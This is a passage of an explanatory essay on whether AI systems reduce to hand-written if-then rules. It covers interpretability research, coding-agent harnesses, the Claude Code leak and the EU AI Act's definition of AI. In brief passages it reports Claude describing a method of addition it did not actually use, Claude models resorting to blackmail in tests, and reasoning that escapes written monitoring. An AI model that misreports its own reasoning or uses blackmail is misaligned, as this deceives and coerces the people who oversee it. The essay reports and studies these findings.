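| 158 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 3.3 |
| 168 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 258 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

No unit singles out 158, but 158 has the highest total. Switching off the first unit still leaves it ahead, 2.3 to 1.5. Without the unit for numbers ending in 8, 158 ties with 157.

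An if-else chain stops at the first condition that applies, whereas here several apply at once and the model adds up their effects. The units also vary in strength from problem to problem, and some don't respond to every problem that fits their pattern. MYCIN's certainty factors are a closer comparison because they let several rules support the same conclusion. But people wrote MYCIN's rules and chose their strengths, while training produced these units.

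Nikankin and colleagues found the same kind of overlap in Llama 3. Switching off every unit for one pattern lowered accuracy on problems that fit the pattern by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Accuracy didn't fall further because units for other patterns still supported the right answer. The model's mistakes also differ from those of a program with a missing rule, because the problems it got wrong had more matching units, on average, than the problems it got right. Those units added less to the correct answer's score.

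The researchers chose the categories of pattern and counted a unit as a match if it overlapped with a pattern by more than about 60%, so the percentage of matched units depends partly on their choices. They also point out that models that split numbers into separate digits may use a different method.

Llama 3's answer to a multiplication problem can change with the phrasing, whereas a program with a rule for multiplication would give the same answer each time. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave the model 2,520 multiplications in three forms. The model got 75% right in ordinary symbols, 97% as Python code and 65% as word problems.

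Researchers found that the same core units are important to a model's arithmetic whether a problem is written in symbols, in words or as code. They then took problems that the model had solved in words or as code but not in symbols, and copied the outputs of these units from the successful run into the failed one. Copying the outputs of about 50 units per layer corrected over 97% of the mistakes in addition and subtraction, and 80 to 85% in multiplication. Copying the outputs of random units corrected almost none.

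So the model uses many of the same units to give its answer in each form. The experiment is weaker evidence about how the model works out the answer, because the successful run had already solved the same problem. The units' roles also seem to vary between forms. On average, only 31% of the shared units fitted exactly the same types of pattern in all three forms, although the overlap was much greater than chance.

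### Adding on a circle

Some networks learn a compact procedure instead. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. For example, 100 + 50 gives 37. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. At first the network memorised these and did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it got nearly all the others right too.

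It had learned to treat numbers as positions on a circle, which is easiest to follow on a clock. Nine o'clock is 270° from the top and five o'clock is 150°. Together they make 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, so 9 + 5 comes to two o'clock. The network then compares the total with the angle of every possible answer c:

score of c = cos(angle of a + angle of b − angle of c)

The cosine is highest when the angles match, so 2 scores 1. The numbers on either side, 1 and 3, score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1. To add the angles, the network uses identities from school trigonometry, such as:

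cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

On a single circle with 113 positions, the right answer would score 1 and the answers next to it 0.998. The network widens this gap by using five circles and adding up their scores. On the first, each number is 14 positions further round than the one before, and on the others the step is 35, 41, 42 or 52. If all five circles counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and its neighbours about −2.

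The network did no better than guessing when Nanda and colleagues removed these five patterns, and slightly better than before when they removed all the others of this kind. The authorship claim is false here, because nobody programmed the network to use trigonometry. A list of 12,769 rules would give the same answers, but the formula explains them far better and contains no conditions.

Similar networks can learn to multiply and take the remainder, but for some time their method looked much messier. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), this was because researchers were analysing it with the wrong mathematical tool. The network turns multiplication into addition by writing numbers as powers and adding the exponents. If the divisor is 5, for instance, 4 is 2² and 3 has the same remainder as 2³. So 4 × 3 becomes 2⁵, or 32, which leaves a remainder of 2, the same as 12 does. Some of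 what looks like a collection of small patterns may therefore be a procedure that nobody has recognised yet.

However, these networks did only one kind of sum, so the compact method may be partly due to the narrow task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which networks learned quite different methods for the same addition problem when the training settings were changed.

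### Tracing Claude's steps

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The model's units often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a substitute for its feed-forward layers with 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. A feature often stands for something recognisable, such as Texas or a number ending in 5. The researchers traced how the features affected one another, then checked the results by changing some of them in the original model.

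In one test, Claude added 36 and 59 using two sets of features at once. One estimated that the sum was near 92, while the other determined that it ended in 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. The last digit came from something like a small lookup table, but Claude had to combine it with the estimate to get 95, so the method is somewhere between a collection of patterns and a procedure.

The feature for adding 6 and 9 also appears in texts that aren't obviously about arithmetic. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps Claude predict the year, 1995, which is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal began. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding 9 and 9, Claude predicted 1998. A rule about the question "what is 36 + 59?" wouldn't explain this.

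When the researchers asked Claude how it had reached 95, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and then add the tens. The researchers had found that it used a different method. Claude presumably learned to explain addition from people's explanations, and learned to do addition separately. A model's statement that it followed a rule is therefore poor evidence that it did.

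Claude can also combine facts in steps. When it is prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas become active and lead to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, Claude's answer changed to "Sacramento". Claude also had a more direct route from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step one.

The clearest evidence of planning came from poems. Given a first line ending in "grab it", Claude wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude began the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" feature changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. The researchers also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in a random sample of 25 poems, and the next line ended in the inserted word 70% of the time. They found features for planned words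 in only about half of the poems they examined, so Claude may not always plan, or their method may sometimes fail to detect it.

The word "like" appears in Claude's second line partly because of a word that comes later. A list of rules for choosing the next word would leave out this important part of the explanation, just as a list of rules for choosing a move would leave out look-ahead in Leela's chess network.

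### Circuits that read like code

Another approach is to train a network to be easier to read. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was not zero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then removed as much of the network as they could without spoiling its performance. The part that remained is called a circuit.

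In Python, text can start with a single or double quotation mark but must end with the same kind. The circuit for this task has 12 parts and nine connections. One unit responds to either kind of opening mark. Another gives a positive number for a double mark and a negative number for a single one. Attention uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's number to the place where the text ends. In code, this would be roughly:

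```
find the opening quotation mark
if its number is positive: close with a double mark
otherwise: close with a single mark
```

The explanation claim is true of this circuit but less true of the one that closes lists, which end in one square bracket, or two if the list is nested. The network averages over all the text so far and checks whether the average is high enough, whereas a programmer would probably count the open brackets.

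For example, two open brackets in ten tokens give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 would tell them apart. But two open brackets in 40 tokens give only 0.05, and the network would wrongly close just one. Gao and colleagues predicted this mistake from the circuit, and the network made it on long lists. Ordinary networks of similar ability made it too, so they may use a similar method. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment caused the opposite mistake. The rule "close every open bracket" matches what the network does with short lists, but it doesn't describe how the network does it.

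At the same level of performance, the circuits in sparse networks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary ones. Each of the three circuits the researchers studied closely still took about a day's work. Some units in them served several functions, and some conveyed information in how strongly they responded as well as in whether they were on or off. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that many single weights in sparse transformers can be explained, unlike in ordinary models.

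The main drawback of sparse networks is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary networks of the same ability. Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse networks ever to match the best models.

### Rules or a model of the board

Researchers have also argued over whether networks learn a "bag of heuristics" (a collection of rules of thumb) or a "world model" (an internal picture of the situation). Much of the debate has been about Othello, a board game in which a player traps a line of the opponent's discs and flips them over. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves from random games. They didn't give it the rules or show it the board, but it learned to suggest legal moves almost every time.

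Li and colleagues then trained a small program to read the colour of each disc from the network's internal numbers, which it did correctly about 98% of the time. When they altered these numbers as if a disc had flipped, the network's suggestions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board. This is good evidence that the network keeps track of the board and uses it to choose moves.

Two years later, other researchers studied how the same kind of network does this. According to Nikankin and colleagues' summary of that work, the network uses many heuristics. One might be that if a player has just moved to a particular square and certain discs lie beside it, those discs have flipped.

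These findings are compatible, because the network can represent the board accurately while computing it from many local rules. A person needs only one rule for flipping discs, which applies in every direction from every square, but the network may have to learn it separately for different parts of the board. In an unusual position, a person can still apply the general rule, while the network may not have learned a local rule that covers it.

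### The Tower of Hanoi

If models worked by applying rules, they ought to be good at following a rule they are given. *The Illusion of Thinking*, a June 2025 paper from Apple, tested this with puzzles including the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three discs and 1,023 for ten.

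Researchers tested models that write out their reasoning before answering, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The models solved it with a few discs but almost never with about ten. Putting the solution procedure in the prompt made little difference.

An ordinary program with these instructions would make no mistakes. A language model has some chance of error at every step, and the chances add up. Suppose it gets each move right with the same probability:

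| Chance of getting each move right | Chance of solving seven discs (127 moves) | Chance of solving ten discs (1,023 moves) |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 28% | 0.003% |
| 99.9% | 88% | 36% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% |

A sudden collapse between seven and ten discs could therefore come from a small, constant error rate. In that case, it would show that the model carries out a stated rule less reliably than code does, not that the model had failed to understand the procedure.

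Alex Lawsen, in a reply that listed Claude as a co-author, objected that the longest solutions didn't fit within the models' output limits. Lawsen asked several models to write a program that would print the moves for 15 discs, and they did well. The objection is reasonable for 15 discs, which need 32,767 moves, but weaker for ten, since 1,023 moves take perhaps 10,000 tokens and the models could write about 64,000. The programs are better evidence that the models knew the procedure, although it is a standard textbook exercise.

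In November 2025, a team at the technology company Cognizant used a small OpenAI model to solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs, which took 1,048,575 moves, without an error. Their code prompted the model several times for each move and accepted an answer once it had appeared sufficiently more often than any other. Current models can instead write and run a short program that solves the puzzle. Both methods rely largely on ordinary code for their exactness.

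### How much remains unexplained

Researchers disagree about how much of a large model they will eventually be able to read. Cammarata is optimistic in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published in October 2026 by the interpretability company Goodfire. Cammarata thinks people can now understand most individual units, even in models with trillions of parameters, and that earlier researchers were misled by weak tools and by flaws in the networks they studied. In the last layer of one well-known image network, almost no units made sense, but at least 99% did after improvements to the network's design that left its size and training data unchanged.

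Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, but it has some support in language models. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, report that units in these models' feed-forward layers have effects that people can describe briefly and predict. But explaining an answer takes more than describing every unit. Someone who knew what each of Llama 3's 3,200 subtraction units responds to would still have to add up their effects to find out why the model answered 158.

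Two of the largest research teams have moved away from trying to explain everything. Google DeepMind's team gave up ambitious reverse-engineering for more practical problems, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Anthropic's researchers got satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried with their 2025 tracing method, and even then the method captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

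Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a similar change at Anthropic. The team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of how neural networks work, but this has proved difficult, and it now concentrates on research that could improve safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so people who read only its written reasoning may miss more. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text are making better progress, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on them, but Lindsey writes that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

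## Hand-written code around language models, 2025 and 2026

A language model on its own can only produce text. For it to fix a bug, ordinary software has to open the files, run the commands and pass the results back to the model. Programmers call this software a harness, and a model and a harness together make an agent. Anthropic's glossary explains that Claude Code, a popular tool for writing software, is the harness and Claude is the model. A tool that only suggests the next piece of code isn't a harness under the definition in *What makes a harness a harness* (2026), because it doesn't keep track of a task.

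The objection could therefore be false of a model but largely true of the product built around it. According to 0xlumos, in *Inside Claude Code's Source Code*, the harness runs on the user's own machine and sends the conversation to the model over the internet. An engineer checking the execution claim would find a lot of branching in the harness and mostly multiplication in the model.

People can also replace the model and keep the harness. Qwen Code, a harness from the Chinese company Alibaba, works with models from seven providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026). A user who switches models keeps nearly all the conditionals but may get much better or worse code.

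### How a coding agent works

Most coding agents run some version of this loop:

```
conversation = instructions + list of tools + user's request
repeat:
    reply = model(conversation)                  <- model's choice
    add the reply to the conversation
    if the reply asks for no tools: stop         <- conditional
    for each tool it asks for:
        if a rule or the user forbids it:        <- conditional
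            result = "permission denied"
        otherwise:
            result = output of the tool
        add the result to the conversation
    if no turns are left: stop                   <- conditional
```

The model chooses which tool to call, how to use it, and when to reply without one. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, a user asks Claude Code to fix the failing tests for the file auth.ts.

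| Turn | What Claude chose to do | What the harness did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run the tests | Ran them and returned three failures |
| 2 | Read auth.ts and the file of tests | Returned the contents of both |
| 3 | Edit auth.ts and run the tests again | Made the edit and reported that all three tests passed |
| 4 | Describe the fix, without asking for a tool | Stopped |

None of the conditionals in the loop refers to bugs or auth.ts. If the user had set a limit of two turns, the harness would have stopped before the edit, and the limit would fully explain why the bug remained. But no rule in the harness explains why Claude read the tests before changing anything, or why it changed the lines it did.

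The permission check is a list of if-then rules. The harness first checks for a rule that forbids the action, then for one that requires the user's approval, then for one that allows it, and applies the first match, much like the eight-rule program for noughts and crosses. If Claude submits several commands joined together, the harness splits them and checks each one, as 0xlumos describes. A rule against deleting files would therefore block "run the tests, then delete this folder", even if another rule allows the tests. When the harness refuses a request, it sends Claude a message saying so, and Claude usually tries something else.

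Such a rule is more dependable than an instruction to the model, though it covers only the actions its author thought to describe. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, compared eight harnesses in April and July 2026 and found that developers were moving some behavioural rules from the model's written instructions into configuration settings. Claude Code has also moved in the other direction, by giving a trained network many of the decisions about permission. In its auto mode, now the default for most people who use it in a terminal, a second model reviews most actions instead of the user, although the harness still asks the user whenever a written rule requires it.

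### The Claude Code leak

On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally included a debugging file in an update to Claude Code. The file pointed to an archive of the harness's full source code, which developers copied widely within hours, as Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* reports. Estimates of the code's size vary widely. akitaonrails (2026) puts it at 512,000 lines of TypeScript code in 1,900 files, while Vaughan's (2026) *Claude Code Source Leak* puts the same version at 163,318 lines. Anthropic blamed human error. The leak didn't include Claude's parameters, according to Nolan's (2026) *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*.

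The code contains many if-then-else rules. *Claude Code Exposed* (bits-bytes-nn, 2026) quotes one that stops Claude when it seems to be making little progress. Once Claude has continued a task at least three times, the harness stops it if the last two checks each found fewer than 500 new tokens. Otherwise Claude can continue until it has used 90% of its budget.

Another conditional shows how much easier it is to repair a harness than a model. When a conversation gets too long, the harness has Claude summarise it, and it used to keep retrying if this failed. According to a comment in the code, 1,279 sessions had each failed at least 50 times in a row, wasting about 250,000 requests a day. The fix was to stop after three failures. When Claude models resorted to blackmail in tests, Anthropic's researchers had no equivalent line of code to change.

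*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) cites a study that classified about 1.6% of Claude Code's codebase as AI decision logic and the other 98.4% as the surrounding harness. These percentages don't measure how much the model contributes, because the codebase doesn't contain the model, so they support the objection less than they seem to. Deleting half of the harness would roughly double the first percentage without making Claude any more capable.

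It also isn't clear that people wrote most of this code. Tech Trenches' *The Snake That Ate Itself* quotes Boris Cherny, Claude Code's lead engineer, as saying in December 2025 that Claude Code had written all of his contributions to it in the previous 30 days, including 40,000 added lines. In March 2026 Cherny said that Claude Code had written all of its own code. People still decided what the harness should do, but a language model apparently wrote many of its conditionals. The claim that people wrote the rules, which was true of MYCIN, is therefore doubtful here even for the part of the product that consists of explicit rules.

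### Marcus's argument

In April 2026 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* that the leak had vindicated his view, held for 25 years, that neural networks need to work alongside symbolic AI. Symbolic AI is the tradition of explicit symbols and rules that produced expert systems, and its combination with neural networks is known as neurosymbolic AI. His main evidence was print.ts, which he described as a 3,167-line "kernel" at the centre of Claude Code. He called it in large part a big if-then conditional, with 486 branch points and up to 12 levels of nested conditionals. Marcus concluded that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scaling, which means training larger models with more data and computing power.

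Marcus is right that Claude Code combines a network with a large amount of explicit code, but print.ts is a poor example of what makes it good at programming. The 3,167 lines are a single function in this 5,594-line file, according to Engineer's Codex's *Diving into Claude Code's Source Code Leak*. The file is named after the "print" option, which makes Claude Code carry out one request and exit, so that other programs can use it. According to coder-rocks' *Inside Claude Code*, the harness runs this code when someone selects that option and otherwise starts an ordinary interactive session. The main loop, which serves both modes, is in a different file, the 1,729-line query.ts.

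According to Tech Trenches, the long function handles interruptions, limits on the number of requests, logging in to Amazon's cloud service, loading plugins and switching between models, among other tasks. One programmer thought it should be eight to ten separate modules. Vaughan notes that the figure of 486 is the function's cyclomatic complexity, which counts the places where a program can branch, including loops. Programmers usually take a high number as a warning that the code will be hard to test and change. Marcus admits in a footnote that the symbolic part of Claude Code is "a mess".

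These conditionals are also very different from the rules in an expert system. R1's rules contained the knowledge that made it useful, such as which cable a disk drive needed, whereas a conditional that makes Claude Code wait after too many requests contains no knowledge of programming. If any explicit code counted as symbolic AI, adding a login page to a chatbot would make it neurosymbolic. One reader replied to Marcus that companies had surrounded language models with explicit code almost from the start, and that the checks for unacceptable text in GPT-3, a model from 2020, used simple text matching.

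Claude Code also contains text matching. One file searches for swear words and terms such as "awful" to detect frustrated users, which many programmers found funny in a product from an AI company. A developer named Kim told Scientific American that this costs almost nothing, whereas using a language model would be expensive at Claude Code's scale. Kim added that the result doesn't change Claude's replies and only helps Anthropic track how often users get frustrated.

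Some retellings described the conditionals as part of the model itself. Solovyova, in *Claude Model's Architecture Questioned*, describes a Claude model that sends each input down one of 486 paths and combines fixed rules with learned patterns to get its answer. The leak can't support this, because the leaked files contained the harness and not the model. A network's code contains a few conditionals, but they are unrelated to print.ts.

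A better argument for Marcus's view would start with the tools Claude uses. In the auth.ts example, ordinary code ran the tests, found three failures and later confirmed the fix had worked. Anthropic warns in its glossary that without such a check, only the agent decides whether it has finished. The proof checker Lean has a similar role in AlphaProof, which Marcus also counts as neurosymbolic. But the tests in the example belong to the user's project, and Claude decided when to run them and what to do about the failures. A University of Virginia course teaches nearly the opposite of Marcus's view, that the harness "doesn't make Claude smart" and only gives it a workspace.

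### Separating the model from the harness

The most direct way to settle this would be to test one model in a simple harness and an elaborate one, then test different models in the same harness. Published comparisons often vary the model and the harness together.

The smallest harness that Barbaste and colleagues examined, mini-SWE-agent, has about 100 lines of code. Its only tool lets the model type commands, and it stops when the agent reaches a limit on cost or steps. It has no permission system or way to shorten a long conversation. On SWE-bench Verified, a test in which agents fix real problems from open-source software projects, its developers still report scores in the same range as harnesses a thousand times larger.

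This is good evidence that an agent doesn't need hundreds of hand-written branches to fix bugs well. It doesn't show that a larger harness adds nothing, because developers measured their own systems, at different times and with different models. A strong model in mini-SWE-agent might match a weaker one in an elaborate harness. Barbaste and colleagues think the extra code mostly provides things the test doesn't measure, such as safety, error recovery and cost control.

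In a system called Agentless, people also fixed the order of the main steps. It always locates the problem, writes a repair, and then checks it. Claude Code instead lets the model decide what to do next. Barbaste and colleagues note that, on another version of SWE-bench, Agentless was competitive with agents that run in a loop. A hand-written plan can therefore replace some of the model's choices, at least for a task that nearly always has the same stages. The model still has to find the faulty code and write the repair.

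A more recent comparison appears to favour the elaborate harness. *Taking the PULSE of Enterprise Workflows* (2026) tested how well agents could work out the current state of a business project from its files. Claude Code with the model Opus 5.5 scored 52.7 out of 100 on a measure that penalises missing and incorrect items, nearly double the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a much simpler harness. But the researchers warn that they compared complete agents, not the models in isolation.

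Interpreting that difference would require two more tests. If GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 50 in Claude Code's harness, most of the improvement would come from the harness. If it still scored under 30 there, and Opus 5.5 scored about 50 in the simple harness, most of the improvement would come from the model. Both could also matter, because a stronger model may make better use of good search tools.

The best support for Marcus comes from an experiment that Barbaste and colleagues describe, in which a program automatically improved a harness. The harness started with a single tool for typing commands, as in mini-SWE-agent, and the program changed its code using feedback from the agent's attempts. The improvement came from better tools, long-term memory and the code connecting the parts, while changing only the model's general instructions did not help. The new harness also worked with models from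 other families. Explicit code can therefore improve an agent without further training its model, as Marcus says. But the experiment didn't compare that gain with the gain from a larger or better-trained model, so it doesn't support his claim that scaling isn't the reason for Claude Code's success.

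## Where EU law separates written rules from AI, 2021 to 2026

In the European Union, a company's legal duties can depend on whether its software is AI. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans some uses of AI systems and sets requirements for others that it classes as high-risk, such as deciding who is eligible for public benefits. According to Data Protection Report, a law firm's blog, the maximum fines are 7% of annual worldwide turnover for a banned practice and 3% for breaking the high-risk rules. Most of the Act doesn't apply to software that isn't an AI system, so lawyers need a way to tell AI from ordinary programs full of if-then rules.

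### From a list of techniques to "infers"

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, first defined AI partly by listing techniques. Its 2021 proposal, reprinted with comments from three governments in *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021), defined an AI system as software that was developed with at least one technique from an annex and that produces outputs such as predictions or decisions for objectives set by people. The annex listed machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based approaches (including expert systems), and a third group of statistical, search and optimisation methods. MYCIN, Deep Blue and AlexNet would all have qualified, and a program that predicted next month's sales by averaging past ones arguably would have too.

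National governments, which negotiate EU laws in the Council of the EU, wanted a narrower definition. In November 2021 the Council's presidency proposed that an AI system must work out how to achieve its objectives through "learning, reasoning or modelling". The presidency wanted to exclude traditional software that people don't normally consider AI, according to the Council's *Presidency compromise text* (2021). A year later the Council removed the third group, limiting the definition to machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches (Pingen, *Council's Common Position on Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2023).

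The final definition contains no list. It closely follows one that the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, revised in 2023. Article 3(1) of the Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input "how to generate outputs", which can be predictions, recommendations, decisions or new content such as text. The system must be able to work with some independence from people. It may, but need not, keep learning after its release.

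Most of the difficulty is in the word "infers". MYCIN used facts about a blood sample to infer which organism a patient probably had, whereas ID3 inferred the rules themselves from labelled examples. The OECD's *What is AI*, a post on its website, explains that the term also covers this second kind of inference, which happens while developers are building the system.

The European Commission's *Recital 12*, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, says the definition of AI should not cover systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations" ("natural persons" are human beings, as opposed to companies). This almost reverses the objection, because a program that was only a set of rules written by people would apparently not be AI under this definition. But the same recital includes approaches that infer from "encoded knowledge",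 which describes expert systems, whose rules were also written by people. Data Protection Report calls this a contradiction.

### The Commission's guidelines

The European Commission published guidelines on the definition in February 2025 and issued the final version, *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), on 29 July. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation.

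In paragraph 39 the Commission counts expert systems, reasoning engines and "search and optimisation methods" as AI techniques, and gives early expert systems for medical diagnosis as one example. Paragraph 46 excludes "basic data processing", in which a program follows fixed rules written by people, without using learning, reasoning or modelling at any stage. An example is a database search for every customer who bought a certain product last month.

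Paragraph 48 excludes "classical heuristics", practical methods for finding good approximate answers. The Commission gives the example of a chess program that, like Shannon's, uses minimax and a heuristic evaluation function. It notes that such a program can assess positions without first learning from data.

The definition also excludes some programs that learn. Paragraph 42 excludes systems that use machine learning to speed up or approximate established methods of optimisation, and the next paragraph gives the example of a weather model that uses learned approximations of how clouds behave. Paragraph 49 excludes any system whose performance "a basic statistical learning rule" could match, such as one that predicts tomorrow's temperature from last week's average.

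The table applies these paragraphs to five kinds of program.

| Program | Likely result | Paragraphs for including it | Paragraphs for excluding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet formula | Not AI | None | 46 |
| Adviser like MYCIN | AI | 18 and 39 | 46 and 55, arguably |
| Minimax chess program | Not AI | 39, arguably | 48 |
| Learned decision tree | AI, unless it is very simple | 33 | 49, possibly |
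| Language model | AI | 36 | None |

The spreadsheet is an easy case because a person writes the rule and the program only applies it. This is true even when the result matters a great deal to someone, as it may when a formula marks a loan application "refuse" if the applicant earns less than €20,000. Paragraph 46 mentions standard spreadsheet software without AI features.

Language models are just as clearly AI, because the Commission gives models that learn to predict the next token as an example. The Act regulates general-purpose models in a separate chapter, but a product based on one is a "general-purpose AI system" under the definitions in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*. Claude Code would therefore be an AI system however many hand-written if-then rules surround its model.

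### Where the paragraphs conflict

Paragraph 39 describes a program like MYCIN almost exactly. It is harder to say why paragraph 46 doesn't exclude MYCIN, since people wrote all its rules and it learned nothing from data. The best answer is that paragraph 46 covers only programs without "logic-based inference", and MYCIN's interpreter reasoned by linking rules together to reach a conclusion that nobody had stored for that patient.

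The distinction is sensible, but the Commission doesn't explain how much linking is enough. Suppose a hospital's ordering system displays a warning whenever a doctor prescribes tetracycline for a young child. That is one fixed rule, so the system is probably not AI. In MYCIN, a similar rule was part of an AI system because other rules first had to work out which organisms needed treatment. A program with two or three linked rules could fall on either side. It is also unclear whether MYCIN would still count as AI if a programmer rewrote all its rules as one long chain of if statements that gave the same advice.

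In paragraph 55, the Commission mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" based on predefined rules or on historical or scientific data, but does not explain how they differ from the medical expert systems in paragraph 39.

Paragraph 48 excludes the chess program by name because it needs no prior learning from data, but that is equally true of MYCIN, and search is also on the list in paragraph 39. The OECD post explains nearly the same definition as the Commission, yet it treats Deep Blue, the same kind of program, as an AI system. It points out that the rules of chess were enough for Deep Blue to play legal moves but not good ones, and that the good moves came largely from reasoning about how the game might continue. The views in the post are its writers' own and not necessarily the OECD's.

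Small changes to a chess or checkers program could also change its legal status. Samuel's checkers program learned most of its weights, so the reason in paragraph 48 doesn't apply to it. Stockfish has used a trained network since 2020 and would presumably count as AI too, although it still runs alpha-beta search. If its developers restored the old hand-written evaluation function, Stockfish might no longer count as AI under EU law.

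In paragraph 33, the Commission describes a spam filter trained on emails that people have labelled. The small learned decision tree that tests for "prize", "school" and "loan" fits that description. If a programmer had typed the same six lines from experience, paragraph 46 would exclude them. An inspector couldn't tell the two programs apart from their code and would need records of how developers made them. The legal test in this case is the authorship claim, even though both programs consist entirely of conditionals.

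But some learned trees may be too simple to count as AI. A tree with no tests that predicts house prices would give every house the same average price, and the Commission excludes this kind of baseline in paragraphs 49 to 51 of its guidelines. Each added test makes the tree less basic, but the guidelines contain no threshold. A tree with a single test might not be AI, though a boosted model with 500 trees surely is.

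### Logistic regression and the Commission's critics

The exclusion with the most money at stake concerns logistic regression, a statistical method that banks and insurers often use to estimate risk. It multiplies facts about an applicant by learned weights, adds the results and converts the total to a probability. Each output unit in the past-tense network of 1986 did much the same. Nobody writes the weights, so recital 12's exclusion for human-written rules doesn't apply.

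Even so, the Commission's guidelines mention linear and logistic regression in paragraph 42 as examples of established methods. Data Protection Report, commenting on the February version, suggested that this might exempt many credit scoring and insurance systems from the high-risk rules, but warned that regulators and courts might not follow the guidelines.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights organisation, thinks the Act does cover these systems. ICCL's *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) argues that paragraph 42 is only about optimisation. In paragraph 45 the Commission contrasts improving a system's computational performance with adjusting its "decision making models". An agency that trains a logistic regression to decide who receives public benefits is adjusting a decision-making model, so ICCL concludes that the system is AI. This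 is a reasonable reading of an unclear paragraph. On the other reading, a bank could avoid the high-risk rules by replacing its boosted trees with logistic regression, even though its customers would face the same kind of decision.

ICCL also argues that the guidelines contradict recital 12, under which the capacity to infer takes a system beyond basic data processing. In paragraph 42, the Commission accepts that certain models can infer but denies that they go beyond basic data processing.

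Finally, ICCL objects to two of the Commission's reasons for excluding systems. The first is in paragraph 42, where many years of use is one sign that a system is only basic data processing. ICCL calls this "bizarre", and the Commission applies it inconsistently, since it counts expert systems as AI even though companies have used them since at least 1980. The second reason is poor performance. On a literal reading of paragraph 49, a neural network would not be AI at a shop where it predicted sales no better than last month's average, but would be AI at another shop where it did well. The July version still contains the sentences that ICCL criticised.

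### The case for the Commission

The Commission could hardly have done better, because recital 12 requires it to exclude rules written by people but include systems that reason from knowledge written by people, and these requirements are in tension. A broad reading of "reasoning" would also cover a great deal of ordinary software, which the Council had been trying to avoid since 2021. The OECD post likewise finds "no clear red line" between AI and other software, only a continuum.

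The European Commission asks readers not to apply the definition mechanically and says no complete list of AI systems is possible. Mistakes in applying it may matter less than they seem to, because the Act places no obligations on the vast majority of AI systems. Data Protection Report suggests that the Act may exempt older methods because it is mainly about new technologies whose risks people don't yet fully understand.

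These are good reasons for leaving out spreadsheets and averages, and for accepting some doubtful cases. They are weaker for logistic regression in lending or public benefits, where an old method can treat people as unfairly as a new one. The OECD post similarly says that a simple system isn't necessarily free of risk. The reasons also don't explain why MYCIN should be AI and Deep Blue should not. The Commission could have included minimax chess programs with almost no added burden, since the Act would impose hardly any duties on a program that only plays chess.

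### Amendments and court cases up to December 2026

The EU amended the Act in 2026 without changing the definition of an AI system. Parliament approved the changes in June (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026), and the Council gave final approval later that month (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The amendments delay some requirements, simplify the obligations of smaller organisations and add restrictions on harmful uses such as sexual deepfakes (ALFIE, *EU AI Act implementation*). The Act will now take full effect in 2028. The amendments to Article 3 revise the definition of a safety component and add definitions of small and medium-sized companies (marked-up text, artificialintelligenceact.eu).

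In *The Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition* (2025), the European Commission committed to updating its guidelines as necessary. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have published a revised version.

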